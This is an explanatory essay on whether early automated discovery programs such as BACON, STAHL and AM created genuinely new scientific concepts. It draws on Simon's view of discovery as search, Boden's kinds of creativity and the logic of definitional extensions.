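# Have discovery programs produced new scientific concepts? From BACON and Eurisko to robot scientists and automated AI research

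## What would count as a new concept or framework

Automated scientific discovery is the part of artificial intelligence that builds programs to find laws, concepts, hypotheses or algorithms. The philosopher Margaret Boden points out in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that creativity, invention and discovery were among the goals listed in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people regard as the birth of AI. Since the 1970s, programs have recovered physical laws from tables of measurements, defined mathematical concepts starting from sets, and run their own laboratory experiments. In the 2020s, systems built on large language models have searched for mathematical constructions and carried out machine-learning research.

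People have credited several of these programs with discoveries, but "discovery" covers achievements of very different depth. A program may find a number that nobody had computed, a law that fits the data, or a new term that makes the law shorter. Einstein went further when he replaced gravitational force with curved space-time, because he changed what a law of gravity could be about. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these achievements comes from Herbert Simon's account of discovery as search and Boden's account of creativity.

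### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI and worked on discovery programs, argued in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) that scientific discovery needs no theory of its own. In his account, scientists work as chess players and diagnosing physicians do, using rules of thumb to search through possibilities until one passes a test. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) listed the parts of such a search in *The Search for Regularity*. It has one or more initial states, and operators that turn one state into another. The search space is everything the operators can build from the initial states. Most of these spaces are too large to search completely, so the rules of thumb, called heuristics, favour promising candidates without guaranteeing success. An evaluator, which may be a formula, an experiment or a person, then determines which candidates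 to keep.

In an example from Langley and colleagues, a fixed quantity of gas at 10 degrees Celsius has a volume of 2.36 under a pressure of 1000, 1.18 under 2000 and 0.78 under 3000. At 20 degrees, its volume under a pressure of 1000 is 2.44. A simple search could start with the three columns of measurements, P, V and T, as its initial state. Its operators multiply or divide one column by another, and its evaluator accepts any column that stays constant. A sensible heuristic is to multiply two columns when one falls as the other rises. P times V gives 2360, 2360 and 2340 at 10 degrees, which is constant to within rounding, but 2440 at 20 degrees. Dividing PV by the temperature in kelvins gives about 8.3 throughout, so the search has found the ideal gas law. BACON, a program that looks for laws in numerical data, does a more elaborate search of this kind.

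This result depends on the temperatures being in kelvins. In Celsius, the same division gives 236 at 10 degrees and 122 at 20, and no other product or quotient of the three columns stays constant either. The search would need another operator that adds a constant (273) to a column, or someone would have to convert the thermometer readings first. In both cases, a person does part of the work before the search begins.

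Simon rested his case on programs that started from roughly what the historical discoverers had and reached the same results. That makes search a possible explanation of the human discoveries, though it doesn't prove that people worked that way. He also thought that scientists search among problems, instruments and representations as well as theories, but his account of those searches is thinner. He held that a scientist has to choose a representation before finding the model, or at the same time, and he admitted that he could not explain where some of his own guiding metaphors had come from. The arrival of the digital computer prompted Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw to set out around 1955 to explain human problem solving, and by then they had already settled on computer programs as the form of the theory.

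### Representation, primitives and framework

A representation is the vocabulary, data format and operations in which a program states and changes its hypotheses. Its primitives are the terms and operations that the program starts with and does not define from others. *Computational scientific discovery and cognitive science theories* describes a system that evolves psychological theories, each a small computer program, by trial and error. The system's primitive operators form a theory language, and it can never propose a theory outside that language. A good representation can also make discovery much easier, and Susan Epstein even claims in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* that the right one makes it nearly effortless.

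A program's printed result alone is poor evidence of which concepts the program used. *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) discusses an old geometry program by Herbert Gelernter that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing triangle ABC with triangle ACB. The angle at A is common to both, AB equals AC, and AC equals AB, so the triangles are congruent. The ancient mathematician Pappus had given the same written proof, but he had imagined lifting the triangle out of the plane, turning it over and putting it back. The program could not represent that idea, because it stored a triangle as a list of three letters and had no third dimension. It found the proof by brute-force search.

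A framework is wider than a representation. It is a set of primitives, admissible questions and standards of success within which a field works. Thomas Kuhn's *paradigm*, in its broadest sense, means nearly the same thing. A Routledge reading guide describes a paradigm in this sense as the network of theory, values and goals that guides scientists in their daily work.

### New definitions and new primitives

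Langley and Nordhausen (1986), in *A Framework for Empirical Discovery*, use prime numbers to illustrate how a program could compose new relations out of old ones. One can define multiplication in terms of addition, and "divisor" in terms of multiplication. A prime is then a natural number with exactly two divisors, itself and one. "Prime" is a definitional extension, a new term that one could replace everywhere with an expression in the old vocabulary.

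Logicians have made the idea exact. Call the old language L and the language with the new term L⁺. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on definitions, gives two conditions:

- Eliminability: for every formula of L⁺ there is a formula of L that is provably equivalent to it in L⁺. "There are infinitely many primes" becomes a longer sentence about divisors.
- Conservativeness: any formula of L that one can prove in L⁺, one can also prove in L. The definition of "prime" yields no fact about divisors that was out of reach without it.

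A definition may still add something. As the encyclopedia entry notes, the old language may have had no single predicate for what the new term expresses, even if the new sentences have no new truth-conditions. Langley and Nordhausen stress the practical gain. With the term "prime", it is easy to state that every natural number above one factors into primes in only one way. Calling a concept a "definitional extension" therefore doesn't dismiss it, because someone or something picked a useful definition from endlessly many possible ones.

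A change of primitives goes further than a new definition. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) describes the move from Newton to Einstein as a change in starting assumptions, which replaced absolute time with relative time, separate space and time with a single space-time, and gravitational force with curvature. Formulas that rested on the old assumptions had to change too. Momentum is mv in Newton's physics and mv/√(1 − v²/c²) in Einstein's, where m is mass, v is velocity and c is the speed of light. The two formulas agree almost exactly at everyday speeds, but near the speed of light Einstein's theory contradicts Newton's. A definition alone cannot produce such a contradiction.

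Even this example is less clear than it looks. Physicists can rewrite Newton's own theory with curvature in place of force, in a version called geometrized Newtonian gravitation. The two versions are not equivalent by a criterion of Clark Glymour's. *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (Weatherall 2014) argues that this criterion misses an important sense of equivalence, and that the versions are equivalent by a better one, at least on one natural understanding of Newtonian gravitation. Weatherall and John Manchak also found that postulating a new force field can accommodate a different geometry in Newtonian gravitation, but not in relativity if "force" has its standard meaning. Replacing force with curvature may therefore be a rewording in one theory and a change of substance in the other, and we can't tell which from the word "curvature"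 alone.

Mass is another awkward case. Langley and Nordhausen class it as an intrinsic property, one that observations do not define directly. To get at it one has to assume a law, such as the conservation of momentum when two bodies collide:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = m₁v₁′ + m₂v₂′

Here v is a velocity before the impact and v′ the velocity after it. The law can be rearranged as m₁/m₂ = (v₂′ − v₂)/(v₁ − v₁′), so velocities alone fix the ratio of the masses. Mass is still more than an abbreviation for a ratio of velocity changes, because a body is assumed to keep the same mass from one collision to the next. If A has collided with B, and B with C, the two mass ratios together restrict the velocities that are possible when A collides with C. This restriction does not follow from the earlier velocities without the law. How much credit a program deserves for the concept therefore depends on who supplied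 the form of the law.

Whether a definition satisfies both conditions also depends on the choice of ground language, and if that language is rich enough, the test is of little use. Mathematicians can define almost all their objects in set theory, and programmers can write any algorithm in a general-purpose programming language. A program that starts from either will hardly ever produce something that language can't express. In such cases, it is more useful to compare the program's output with the working vocabulary of specialists.

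### Boden's kinds of creativity

Boden defines a creative idea as one that is valuable and new in either of two senses. A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the mind that has it. A P-creative idea is also H-creative (H for historical) if no one has had it before.

In 1954 Simon worked out why the words in a book follow a regular pattern: about half of the different words occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. His model made the chance of using a word again proportional to the number of times it had already appeared. Before publishing, he searched the literature and found that the statistician G. Udny Yule had built a very similar model in 1924 to explain how many species each genus contains. The central idea was P-creative in Simon and, so far as anyone knows, H-creative in Yule, though Boden warns that historians keep finding earlier originators of famous ideas.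 A footnote in a book Simon knew could have led him to Yule's paper. If he had followed it up, the same equations would not have been a discovery. Likewise, we have to know what was in a program's data before we can call its result even a rediscovery, meaning something people already knew but the program reached on its own.

Boden also distinguishes ideas by how they arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory and transformational creativity both involve a conceptual space, her term for the generative rules of a domain and the range of ideas they allow. Nineteenth-century chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, but benzene did not fit. Friedrich August Kekulé's proposal that its carbon atoms form a closed ring was transformational because it changed a rule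 that defined the space. Other chemists then did exploratory work for many years, finding out what else the new rule allowed.

Boden claims that transforming a conceptual space yields ideas that could not have arisen before, where "could not" is relative to a stated set of rules. A sentence that nobody has ever spoken is only shallowly novel if English grammar already allowed it. Kekulé's idea of a ring-shaped molecule broke the rule that molecules are open strings. Similarly, Euclid's axioms require the angles of a triangle to add up to 180 degrees, and mathematicians reached geometries where they don't by dropping the fifth axiom. Anyone who claims a transformation therefore needs to state the rules and show where the new idea breaks them.

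Boden concedes that no clear line separates exploring from transforming, since any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before. She counts superficial tweaks as exploration and leaves it to judgement which changes are fundamental. Schapiro and colleagues try to replace that judgement with a number. They draw a field as a graph in which each rule points to the assumptions it depends on, and they score each assumption by how many rules depend on it. They prove that an axiom always has the highest score, because whatever depends on a rule also depends on everything that rule depends on. The theorem is sound but is little help in a disputed case, where people would disagree about how to draw the graph.

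Learning also blurs the boundary between exploration and transformation. If a chemist studies ring structures for a year and then proposes a new one, the proposal is exploration relative to what the chemist knew at the end of that year, but may be a considerable transformation relative to what the chemist knew at the start. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) concludes that only a fixed starting point separates transformation from well-prepared exploration. For a program, the obvious starting point is when its designers start it or, for a trained model, the end of training.

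*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) adapts transformation for language models in a workable but narrow form. Each problem P comes with requirements H, which stay fixed, and rules R, which the model may change. The model first draws new rules R′ from p(R′ | P, H, R) and then a solution s from p(s | P, H, R′). The method keeps a rule change only if it preserves the task and its core difficulty and opens a meaningfully different region of solutions. This could change a representation quite deeply, but not a whole framework, because a framework includes the standards of success, which are part of H.

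### Four questions to put to a program

These distinctions lead to four questions about any program with a discovery to its name:

1. What primitives and data did its designers supply?
2. What did the program add, and can one write the addition in the original vocabulary?
3. Who or what judged the result valuable?
4. Was it new to specialists, and did they adopt it?

A list of what the designers supplied has to include choices that are easy to overlook, such as a temperature scale or the permitted forms of a law. If a concept the program adds translates back into the original vocabulary, it is a definitional extension, possibly an excellent one. If it does not, one should be able to name the rule that had excluded it. It also matters who judges the output, because a program may produce thousands of candidates, and a person who picks out the few interesting ones has done some of the discovering.

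An idea can be new to specialists without winning their acceptance. Boden gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. Neglect is therefore only weak evidence against an idea, and adoption is somewhat stronger evidence for it, because specialists have to relearn part of their trade to use a new concept.

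## BACON: finding Kepler's third law in a table of numbers

BACON is a series of programs. Pat Langley wrote the first one in the late 1970s and developed its successors with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. They named it after Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could derive laws from observations by a systematic method. BACON's best-known result is Kepler's third law, which Johannes Kepler published in 1619. If D is a planet's average distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit the Sun, then D³/P² has the same value for every planet.

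### The rules and the Kepler run

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three rules that BACON applies to columns of numbers:

- If X rises as Y rises, compute the ratio X/Y and examine its values.
- If X rises as Y falls, compute the product XY and examine its values.
- If the values of X are nearly constant, propose that X always has this value.

The program treats a column it has computed exactly like a column of measurements, so it can build ratios of products and products of ratios. This lets its simple rules produce squares and cubes.

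BACON.1, the first version, found Kepler's law from three planets. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt BACON in a modern programming language and reproduce the data:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program divides one by the other. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies those two columns and gets D²/P. This new column rises while D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. Using the third rule, it then proposes that D³/P² is 1 for every planet.

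In Miller and Banerjee's version, there are only ten possible relations in a search just long enough to reach Kepler's law, all built from powers of D and P. D³/P² is a straightforward definitional extension, since it can be written in terms of the two original columns.

Data on three planets can also fit other laws. The historian and philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5 fits the same data perfectly, and he suspects that BACON's designers set up its rules to find Kepler's law. His example is weaker than it looks, because a quadratic has three adjustable coefficients and can be made to pass through any three such points, while BACON's law has only one. A fourth planet at distance 16 would distinguish the two laws, because its period would be 64 under Kepler's law and 69 under the quadratic.

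Bradshaw, Langley and Simon report in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (1983) that they debugged early versions of BACON mainly on Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and Snell's law of refraction, so success on those three is poor evidence that the program's rules are general. Joseph Black's law of heat is a better test, because they did not have it in mind when they first built the program.

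### Real measurements and the tolerance they need

Planets A, B and C are invented. As Heeffer notes, Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Zytkow admit in *Scientific Discovery* (1987), the fullest account of the project, that they contrived the figures to fit the law exactly. Real measurements never fit exactly, so the third rule needs a tolerance. In Miller and Banerjee's version, a column counts as constant if every value lies within a chosen percentage of the column's mean.

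BACON.3 worked from realistic figures for the six planets that Kepler knew. From a table of positions it first found each planet's average motion round the Sun, s, which comes out in degrees per day. Since s is 360 divided by the period in days, Kepler's law now says that D³s² is constant. For Mercury this gives 0.387³ × 4.091² = 0.970, and for Mars 1.524³ × 0.524² = 0.972. The other planets agree once one allows for rounding, so this run needed hardly any tolerance. (Heeffer labels the column D³s and puts an apparent mismatch for Earth down to the program's noise margin, but the mismatch disappears when s is squared.)

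Kepler's own distances from 1618 were slightly rougher. With modern periods in years, they give values of D³/P² from 0.991 for Saturn to 1.007 for Mercury, so a tolerance of 1 per cent would have been enough to treat the ratio as constant.

For refraction, the law a program finds depends on its tolerance. Light bends when it passes from air into water, and under Snell's law the sine of the angle of incidence divided by the sine of the angle of refraction is constant, at about 1.33. The standard data for many centuries came from Ptolemy, who measured these angles around AD 160. In his table for air and water, the ratio of the sines runs from 1.25 to 1.34. A program testing whether this ratio is constant would accept Snell's law with a tolerance of 5 per cent but reject it with a tolerance of 1 per cent.

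Heeffer found that a different formula fits all eight of Ptolemy's entries for air and water exactly: r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the angle of incidence and r the angle of refraction. The fit is exact because someone, either Ptolemy or a later translator, had smoothed the figures so that each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. A stricter program that could fit quadratics would have returned this formula instead of the correct law.

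The person who sets the tolerance usually knows the right answer already. Miller and Banerjee follow Langley in counting BACON as able to find a law if any one combination of settings leads to it. This is a fair way to show that the method can reach a known law, but on unfamiliar data nobody would know which settings to trust. Their own version loosens its tolerance whenever it finds nothing, so it always finds some relation eventually.

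### Several variables at once

Later versions handle more variables by working in levels. The simple search for the ideal gas law in the previous section failed when the temperatures were in Celsius. BACON avoids this failure because it can also fit straight lines and treat their slopes and intercepts as new data.

In a run that Langley and colleagues describe, the user chose three amounts of gas (N), three temperatures in Celsius (T) and three pressures (P), and BACON.6 looked up the volume (V) for each of the 27 combinations. It varied the pressure first. For one unit of gas, PV comes to about 2355 at 10 degrees, 2438 at 20 and 2521 at 30. At the second level the program compared these constants with the temperature and found a straight line with a slope of 8.32 and an intercept of 2271.4. Two units of gas doubled both numbers, and three units tripled them. At the third level it therefore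 made both proportional to N:

PV = 8.32NT + 2271.4N = 8.32N(T + 273)

Langley and colleagues say the program in effect introduced the Kelvin scale. It found the number 273, which nobody had put in. But its designers supplied the idea of looking for straight lines, and in BACON.6 the user even lists the forms of law to try. T + 273 is only an abbreviation, and nothing in the program represents the physical claim that no body can be colder than −273 degrees Celsius.

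### Specific heat: a concept or a column of inferred values?

Some variables, such as the liquid used in an experiment, have values like "water" and "mercury" that cannot be used in arithmetic. BACON.4 assigns each of these names a number that it works out from the data. Its designers call these numbers intrinsic properties, and mass and specific heat are two examples.

Black's law describes what happens when two containers of liquid touch and their temperatures even out. If the masses are M₁ and M₂, the starting temperatures T₁ and T₂, and the final temperature T, then

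c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂ = (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)T

Here c is the specific heat, a number that depends only on the liquid. It is 1 for water by convention, and Langley and Zytkow give 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol. Suppose that we don't know those two values and take a kilogram of each liquid:

| First liquid, at 20° | Second liquid, at 60° | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Water | 40.00° |
| Water | Mercury | 21.29° |
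| Water | Alcohol | 32.53° |
| Mercury | Alcohol | ? |

For the three rows with water, the law rearranges to c₂ = (T − 20)/(60 − T), which gives about 0.033 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol. The value for mercury "explains" the final temperature of 21.29 degrees only because we calculated it from that temperature, and Langley and Zytkow call the relation tautological at this stage.

The last row is different because our definitions don't guarantee its result. We can predict from the two stored values that mercury and alcohol will settle at 57.29 degrees, but if every pair of liquids exchanged heat in its own way, the prediction would fail, and 0.033 would describe only mercury next to water. BACON checks this when it replaces the first liquid. The new results agree with the values it stored earlier, so it stops treating those values as specific to water and associates them with the second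 liquid alone.

The number of experiments saved grows quickly with the number of liquids. Ten liquids make 45 different pairs, but with water fixed at 1, nine experiments are enough to find the other nine specific heats, and the remaining 36 pairs test the law. Specific heat is therefore a useful concept, much as mass is in the collisions of the previous section. Langley and Zytkow also maintain that one can eliminate it and state everything in terms of observable quantities. On their account, BACON has added a definitional extension and an empirical law that makes the definition useful.

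Black's own concept was richer. His data came from an experiment Daniel Fahrenheit had done at least 24 years earlier, which other scientists had since misread. They assumed that a liquid's influence on the final temperature of a mixture depended on its volume or weight, so they were confused when mercury, though heavier, had less effect than the same volume of water. Black distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which a thermometer measures. Bradshaw and colleagues think he may already have suspected that the total quantity of heat stays the same when bodies mix.

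They also sketch a version of BACON that starts from this assumption. It would need almost no search, because the form of the law follows at once and data are needed only to show that different liquids have different specific heats. The designers would then have supplied the idea of conserved heat. The version that works from data alone does not use that idea, but it produces only a coefficient, with no concept of heat as a quantity.

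People also had to present the experiments in a suitable order. Suppose that BACON.4 starts with a kilogram of water at 20 degrees and varies the mass M of a second body of water at 40 degrees. The final temperature is 20(1 + 2M)/(1 + M), and Langley and Zytkow report that BACON's rules cannot find this relation. In the successful runs, the temperatures always came first. Zytkow's later program FAHRENHEIT depends less on the order because it can set aside a variable that causes difficulty and return to it later. BACON.5 shortens the search by assuming that the two bodies play the same role in the law. This is true of Black's law, but the program did not discover the symmetry itself.

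### GLAUBER, STAHL and DALTON

The same group wrote three programs for parts of chemistry that come before or after numerical laws. Langley and colleagues describe all three.

GLAUBER sorts substances into classes. In one run it started from twelve facts, including that hydrochloric acid tastes sour and that it reacts with sodium hydroxide to form sodium chloride. It put four substances that taste salty into one class, then formed two more classes from the remaining facts. It found that every member of one of these two classes reacts with every member of the other to form a member of the salty class. Chemists would call the three classes salts, acids and alkalis. GLAUBER represents each class only as a list of its members, so its concepts are definitional extensions too.

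DALTON works out how many atoms make up a molecule. It tries simple models first and keeps one that leaves the number of atoms of each element unchanged in the reaction. For water it proposed one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen, the same mistaken answer John Dalton gave. The program had a better starting point than Dalton because its designers had built in the distinction between atoms and molecules, which he did not make.

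STAHL infers what substances consist of, and it is the most interesting of the three here because it reconstructed two rival theories of burning. In the eighteenth century many chemists believed that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. Zytkow and Simon (1986), in *A Theory of Historical Discovery*, gave STAHL two reactions as those chemists would have described them:

1. Charcoal + air → phlogiston + ash + air
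2. Calx of iron (iron oxide) + charcoal + air → iron + ash + air

STAHL cancels anything that appears on both sides of a reaction. Without the air, the first reaction implies that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. STAHL substitutes this into the second reaction and cancels the ash, which leaves calx of iron + phlogiston → iron. It concludes that iron is a compound of calx and phlogiston, as the phlogiston theorists did. Given further reactions, it also identified phlogiston with hydrogen, as Henry Cavendish and others did in the 1760s.

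Zytkow and Simon report that the same kinds of inference also account for Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory. They attribute the rival theories to the order of events, because what STAHL concludes from a reaction depends on what it has already inferred from earlier ones. This is a good explanation of how sensible people could reach opposite conclusions, and it makes the phlogiston theory look much less foolish.

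This is not a change of framework. Phlogiston was already in the program's input, because people at the time took the escape of fire for the escape of a substance. STAHL applies the same rules, the same question (what is this made of?) and the same standard of success to both theories. It also ignores the amount of each substance in a reaction, so it could not have come to treat weight as decisive evidence.

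STAHL came closer to needing a new concept when its inferences went wrong. It inferred from some reactions of mercury that mercury contains calx of mercury and that calx of mercury contains mercury, which would make mercury part of itself. Chemists with the same problem had introduced a distinction between "calx of mercury" and "calx of mercury proper". The 1984 version of STAHL could not introduce such a distinction. Langley and colleagues proposed extending it to trace the faulty reaction and either reject it or restate it with a new concept.

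### Had people already done the hard part?

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* that people had done most of the discovery before BACON started, by choosing the two variables, cleaning the data and posing the question.

Snell's law supports them best. BACON.4 has no rule that would lead it to sines, so its designers told it to examine them. BACON.5 started from the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, whose ratio is the sine. Kepler had failed to discover the law because he could not find the right quantities. In 1604 he drew a diagram of light entering water and looked for two line segments in it whose ratio stays constant. Heeffer lists eleven hypotheses that Kepler tried without finding the correct pair, which was in the same diagram.

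The data for that run also look as if someone had calculated them from the law. They describe light passing between a vacuum and water, although Heeffer points out that such an experiment was not feasible in the early seventeenth century. One of the "sines" in the table is 1.152, and no angle has a sine greater than 1.

The case of Kepler's third law is less clear. Bradshaw and colleagues call the law a product of "pure Baconian induction" because no theory of the time dictated its form. Heeffer replies that Kepler believed God had ordered the universe by geometry and harmony, and habitually took a proportion from mathematics or music and then compared it with the observations. Kepler wrote that the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May and found that it agreed with his seventeen years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations.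 This sounds more like testing a guess than working through a series of ratios. But Kepler did not record where the guess came from, so Heeffer goes too far when he says that we can safely rule out induction from data.

Yulin Qin and Simon studied the question experimentally in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave the planetary data to 14 people without saying what the numbers stood for, and four of them found the law. A person can therefore get from the two columns to the law without any astronomy, so a search of BACON's kind is at least humanly possible. But this last step isn't trivial, since ten people failed at it. We can learn little about Kepler from the experiment, because the participants knew that there were two columns to relate and presumably expected a relation to exist. Kepler had to decide that distance and period were worth comparing,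 and he had many other patterns in mind.

BACON's designers had conceded much of the objection before 1992. Langley and colleagues state that the programmer provides the relevant variables, and that they aim to find methods sufficient for making a discovery, whatever the historical details. Langley and Zytkow agree that the programs do poorly as detailed models of history. The 1987 book includes a guess that finding laws in data takes up only 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time, a figure Heeffer considers too high.

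They also reply that human discoverers sometimes got their variables from other people too. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher who heard about the four known wavelengths of the hydrogen spectrum at a lecture in 1884. He found a formula that fitted them and correctly predicted further lines, about thirty years before Niels Bohr explained why it worked. Balmer is still credited with the discovery, although physicists had measured the wavelengths.

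I think this reply works for cases like Balmer's but not for Snell's law, where most of the problem was choosing the quantities. Balmer's formula was also new, whereas the historical laws of physics and chemistry that BACON found were all rediscoveries. BACON's designers hoped that other programs would supply its variables.

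## AM: inventing mathematical concepts from set theory

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford, started from simple ideas about sets and lists, defined new concepts from them and looked for relations among the results. Unlike BACON, which looked for laws in tables whose columns people had chosen, AM was given no table and no problem to solve. Lenat (1976) reports that it reached the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. AM did not prove its conjectures, because Lenat had not given it any notion of proof.

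### Concepts, heuristics and the agenda

AM starts with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, union, equality and the composition of two operations. Each concept is a record with about 25 slots, which Lenat calls facets, for information such as its definition, examples, generalizations and estimated worth. Most facets are blank at first, and AM works by filling them in and checking them. This sometimes produces a new concept, with blank facets of its own.

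About 250 heuristics guide the work, and Lenat lists 242 of them in an appendix. These are typical:

- If some but not most examples of X are also examples of Y, define a new concept for the things that are both.
- If X has very few examples, consider generalizing X.
- If the values of a function have an order, look at the inputs that give extreme values.

At any moment there are thousands of facets that AM could work on, but a task takes ten or twenty seconds of computing, so it can try only a small fraction of them. The heuristics therefore put promising tasks on an agenda, together with reasons for doing them. Each reason has a rating R between 0 and 1000, and AM always takes the task with the highest priority. In outline, the formula is

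priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

where A, F and C are the worths of the action, the facet and the concept. Three reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 combine to about 245, so they count for less than a single reason rated 400. The concept has the largest weight, which keeps AM working on concepts it already rates highly. A concept's rating rises when AM finds something surprising about it.

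AM does not depend heavily on the exact ranking of its tasks. When Lenat made it alternate between the top task and a random one, its speed only halved. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a version of the thesis's evaluation chapter, adds that AM still worked, though noticeably worse, when every concept began with the same worth. Most of the guidance must therefore come from the heuristics that propose tasks, since only they can add tasks to the agenda.

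### From equal lists to numbers

Early in a run, AM looked for examples of equality and found very few, so a heuristic suggested generalizing it. A small change to a definition is enough to do this. In Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, one would naturally define equality for lists in terms of shorter lists. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if

1. their first elements are equal, and
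2. the lists that remain without those elements are equal.

Deleting the first condition makes the definition true of any two lists of the same length, so AM could get from "equal" to "same size" without being able to count.

It then applied an operation called CANONIZE, which takes a relation and a broader version of it. Here these were equality and same size. CANONIZE looks for a function f such that

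x and y have the same size if and only if f(x) = f(y).

The function AM found replaces every element of a list with the token T, so the lists (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, calls the results "bags of Ts". A bag is an unordered collection that can contain the same thing more than once. AM reached this concept at its 44th task, and Lenat named it "Numbers".

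Operations on bags now corresponded to arithmetic. Combining (T T) and (T T T) gives (T T T T T), or 2 + 3 = 5. To multiply two bags, AM replaced each element of one with a copy of the other and removed the inner brackets. It also reached multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition. When all four agreed, it gave multiplication a high worth.

Haase objects that AM had found only a special kind of bag, and that Lenat supplied the connection between (T T T) and all collections of three things when he chose the name "Numbers". This is a fair warning against reading too much into the name, but the bags do behave like numbers, and what AM later found about them is true of numbers. The concept is a definitional extension, since one can always write out the bags in full.

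### Primes and Goldbach's conjecture

Lenat prints an edited trace of what happened next. AM had defined the divisors of a number, and it found 26 examples. It then looked for numbers with very few divisors, as extreme cases. It found none with no divisors, only the number 1 with a single divisor, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three.

All 11 numbers with three divisors that AM examined were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. For example, 169 has the divisors 1, 13 and 169, and its square root, 13, has the divisors 1 and 13. The reverse also held in every case AM tried. AM estimated the chance of a coincidence at below one in a thousand and raised the interestingness of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers "Primes".

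The number 2 in this account is Lenat's translation of "pair", a concept AM already had from its work on sets. AM had looked for numbers whose set of divisors is a pair. Haase describes this step as AM noticing that some factorizations are pairs. AM also found primes separately, as the numbers that are not the product of two smaller numbers.

Next AM turned to the inverse of multiplication, which gives all the bags of numbers above 1 that have a given product. For 12, these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM drew 13 conjectures from this one example and tested them on 26 known cases. Two survived, one of which was that there is always a bag containing only primes. At the next task, after excluding 0 and 1, AM found that there is never more than one such bag, which is the theorem that prime factorization is unique.

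AM treated addition in the same way. It drew 17 conjectures from the number 6. One was that every number is the sum of two primes, since 6 is the sum of 3 and 3. This fails for 11. AM then isolated the numbers that are the sum of two primes and found that they seem to include every even number above 2, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

Haase gives a different ending, in which AM restricted addition to primes and noticed that the sums were exactly the even numbers. That can't be quite right, because 2 + 3 = 5, which is odd. According to Lenat, AM also required the sum to be prime, which led to a different concept. If p + q = r and all three are prime, then p or q must be 2, since two odd primes have an even sum. The other two primes therefore differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, and Lenat calls them prime pairs.

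AM predicted that unique factorization would be useful and that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". The judgement is sensible, but the apparent mathematical taste behind it came from Lenat's own standard. Lenat explains in a footnote that when AM defined primes as an extreme case of divisors, a heuristic attached a note to the new concept that conjectures linking it to multiplication or division would be natural and useful. Goldbach's conjecture is about addition, so the note did not apply.

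### Two ideas that were new to Lenat

Since people had known about primes for over two thousand years, Lenat could easily have built in a path to them without realizing it. In *Evaluating AM* he therefore uses a stricter test, counting an idea as new only if neither he nor the user already knew it. By this standard, AM produced two new ideas.

The more important one came from the opposite extreme to primes. AM defined a number n as maximally divisible if every smaller number has fewer divisors. If d(n) is the number of divisors of n, this means

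d(m) < d(n) for every m < n.

The first maximally divisible numbers are 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 and 120. AM factored numbers like these into primes and found a regularity, and Lenat then worked out a small theory by hand. One simple regularity is that the powers never increase from one prime to the next, as in 120 = 2³ × 3 × 5. For example, 18 = 2 × 3² can't be maximally divisible, because swapping the powers gives 2² × 3 = 12, a smaller number with just as many divisors.

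Lenat later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published the same definition in 1915, under the name "highly composite numbers", and had found the same regularity. Lenat says his own results overlap only partly with Ramanujan's and that the methods are very different. The definition was P-creative, like Simon's model of word frequencies.

It is still the best evidence that AM could explore ideas its designer had not planned for. In a passage he left out of the formatted chapter, Lenat recalls being unhappy that AM spent so long on these numbers, because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. AM continued because it had several recorded reasons to, including that primes had already proved interesting and that these numbers were their converse.

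The other idea came after Lenat added about twenty concepts from plane geometry. AM found that any angle from 0 to 180 degrees can be made, to within one degree, by adding two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees. This is a pleasant, though not deep, application of Goldbach's conjecture. It follows from the conjecture because every odd number is next to an even one.

The rest of AM's output was mixed. By Lenat's count, it defined about 200 new concepts. He considered 130 acceptable, in that a mathematician might have looked into them, including about two dozen he considered significant. The other sixty or seventy were "real losers". One operation tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, True or False, into a third. AM also repeatedly composed the operation Compose with itself until it produced one that took five other operations as inputs.

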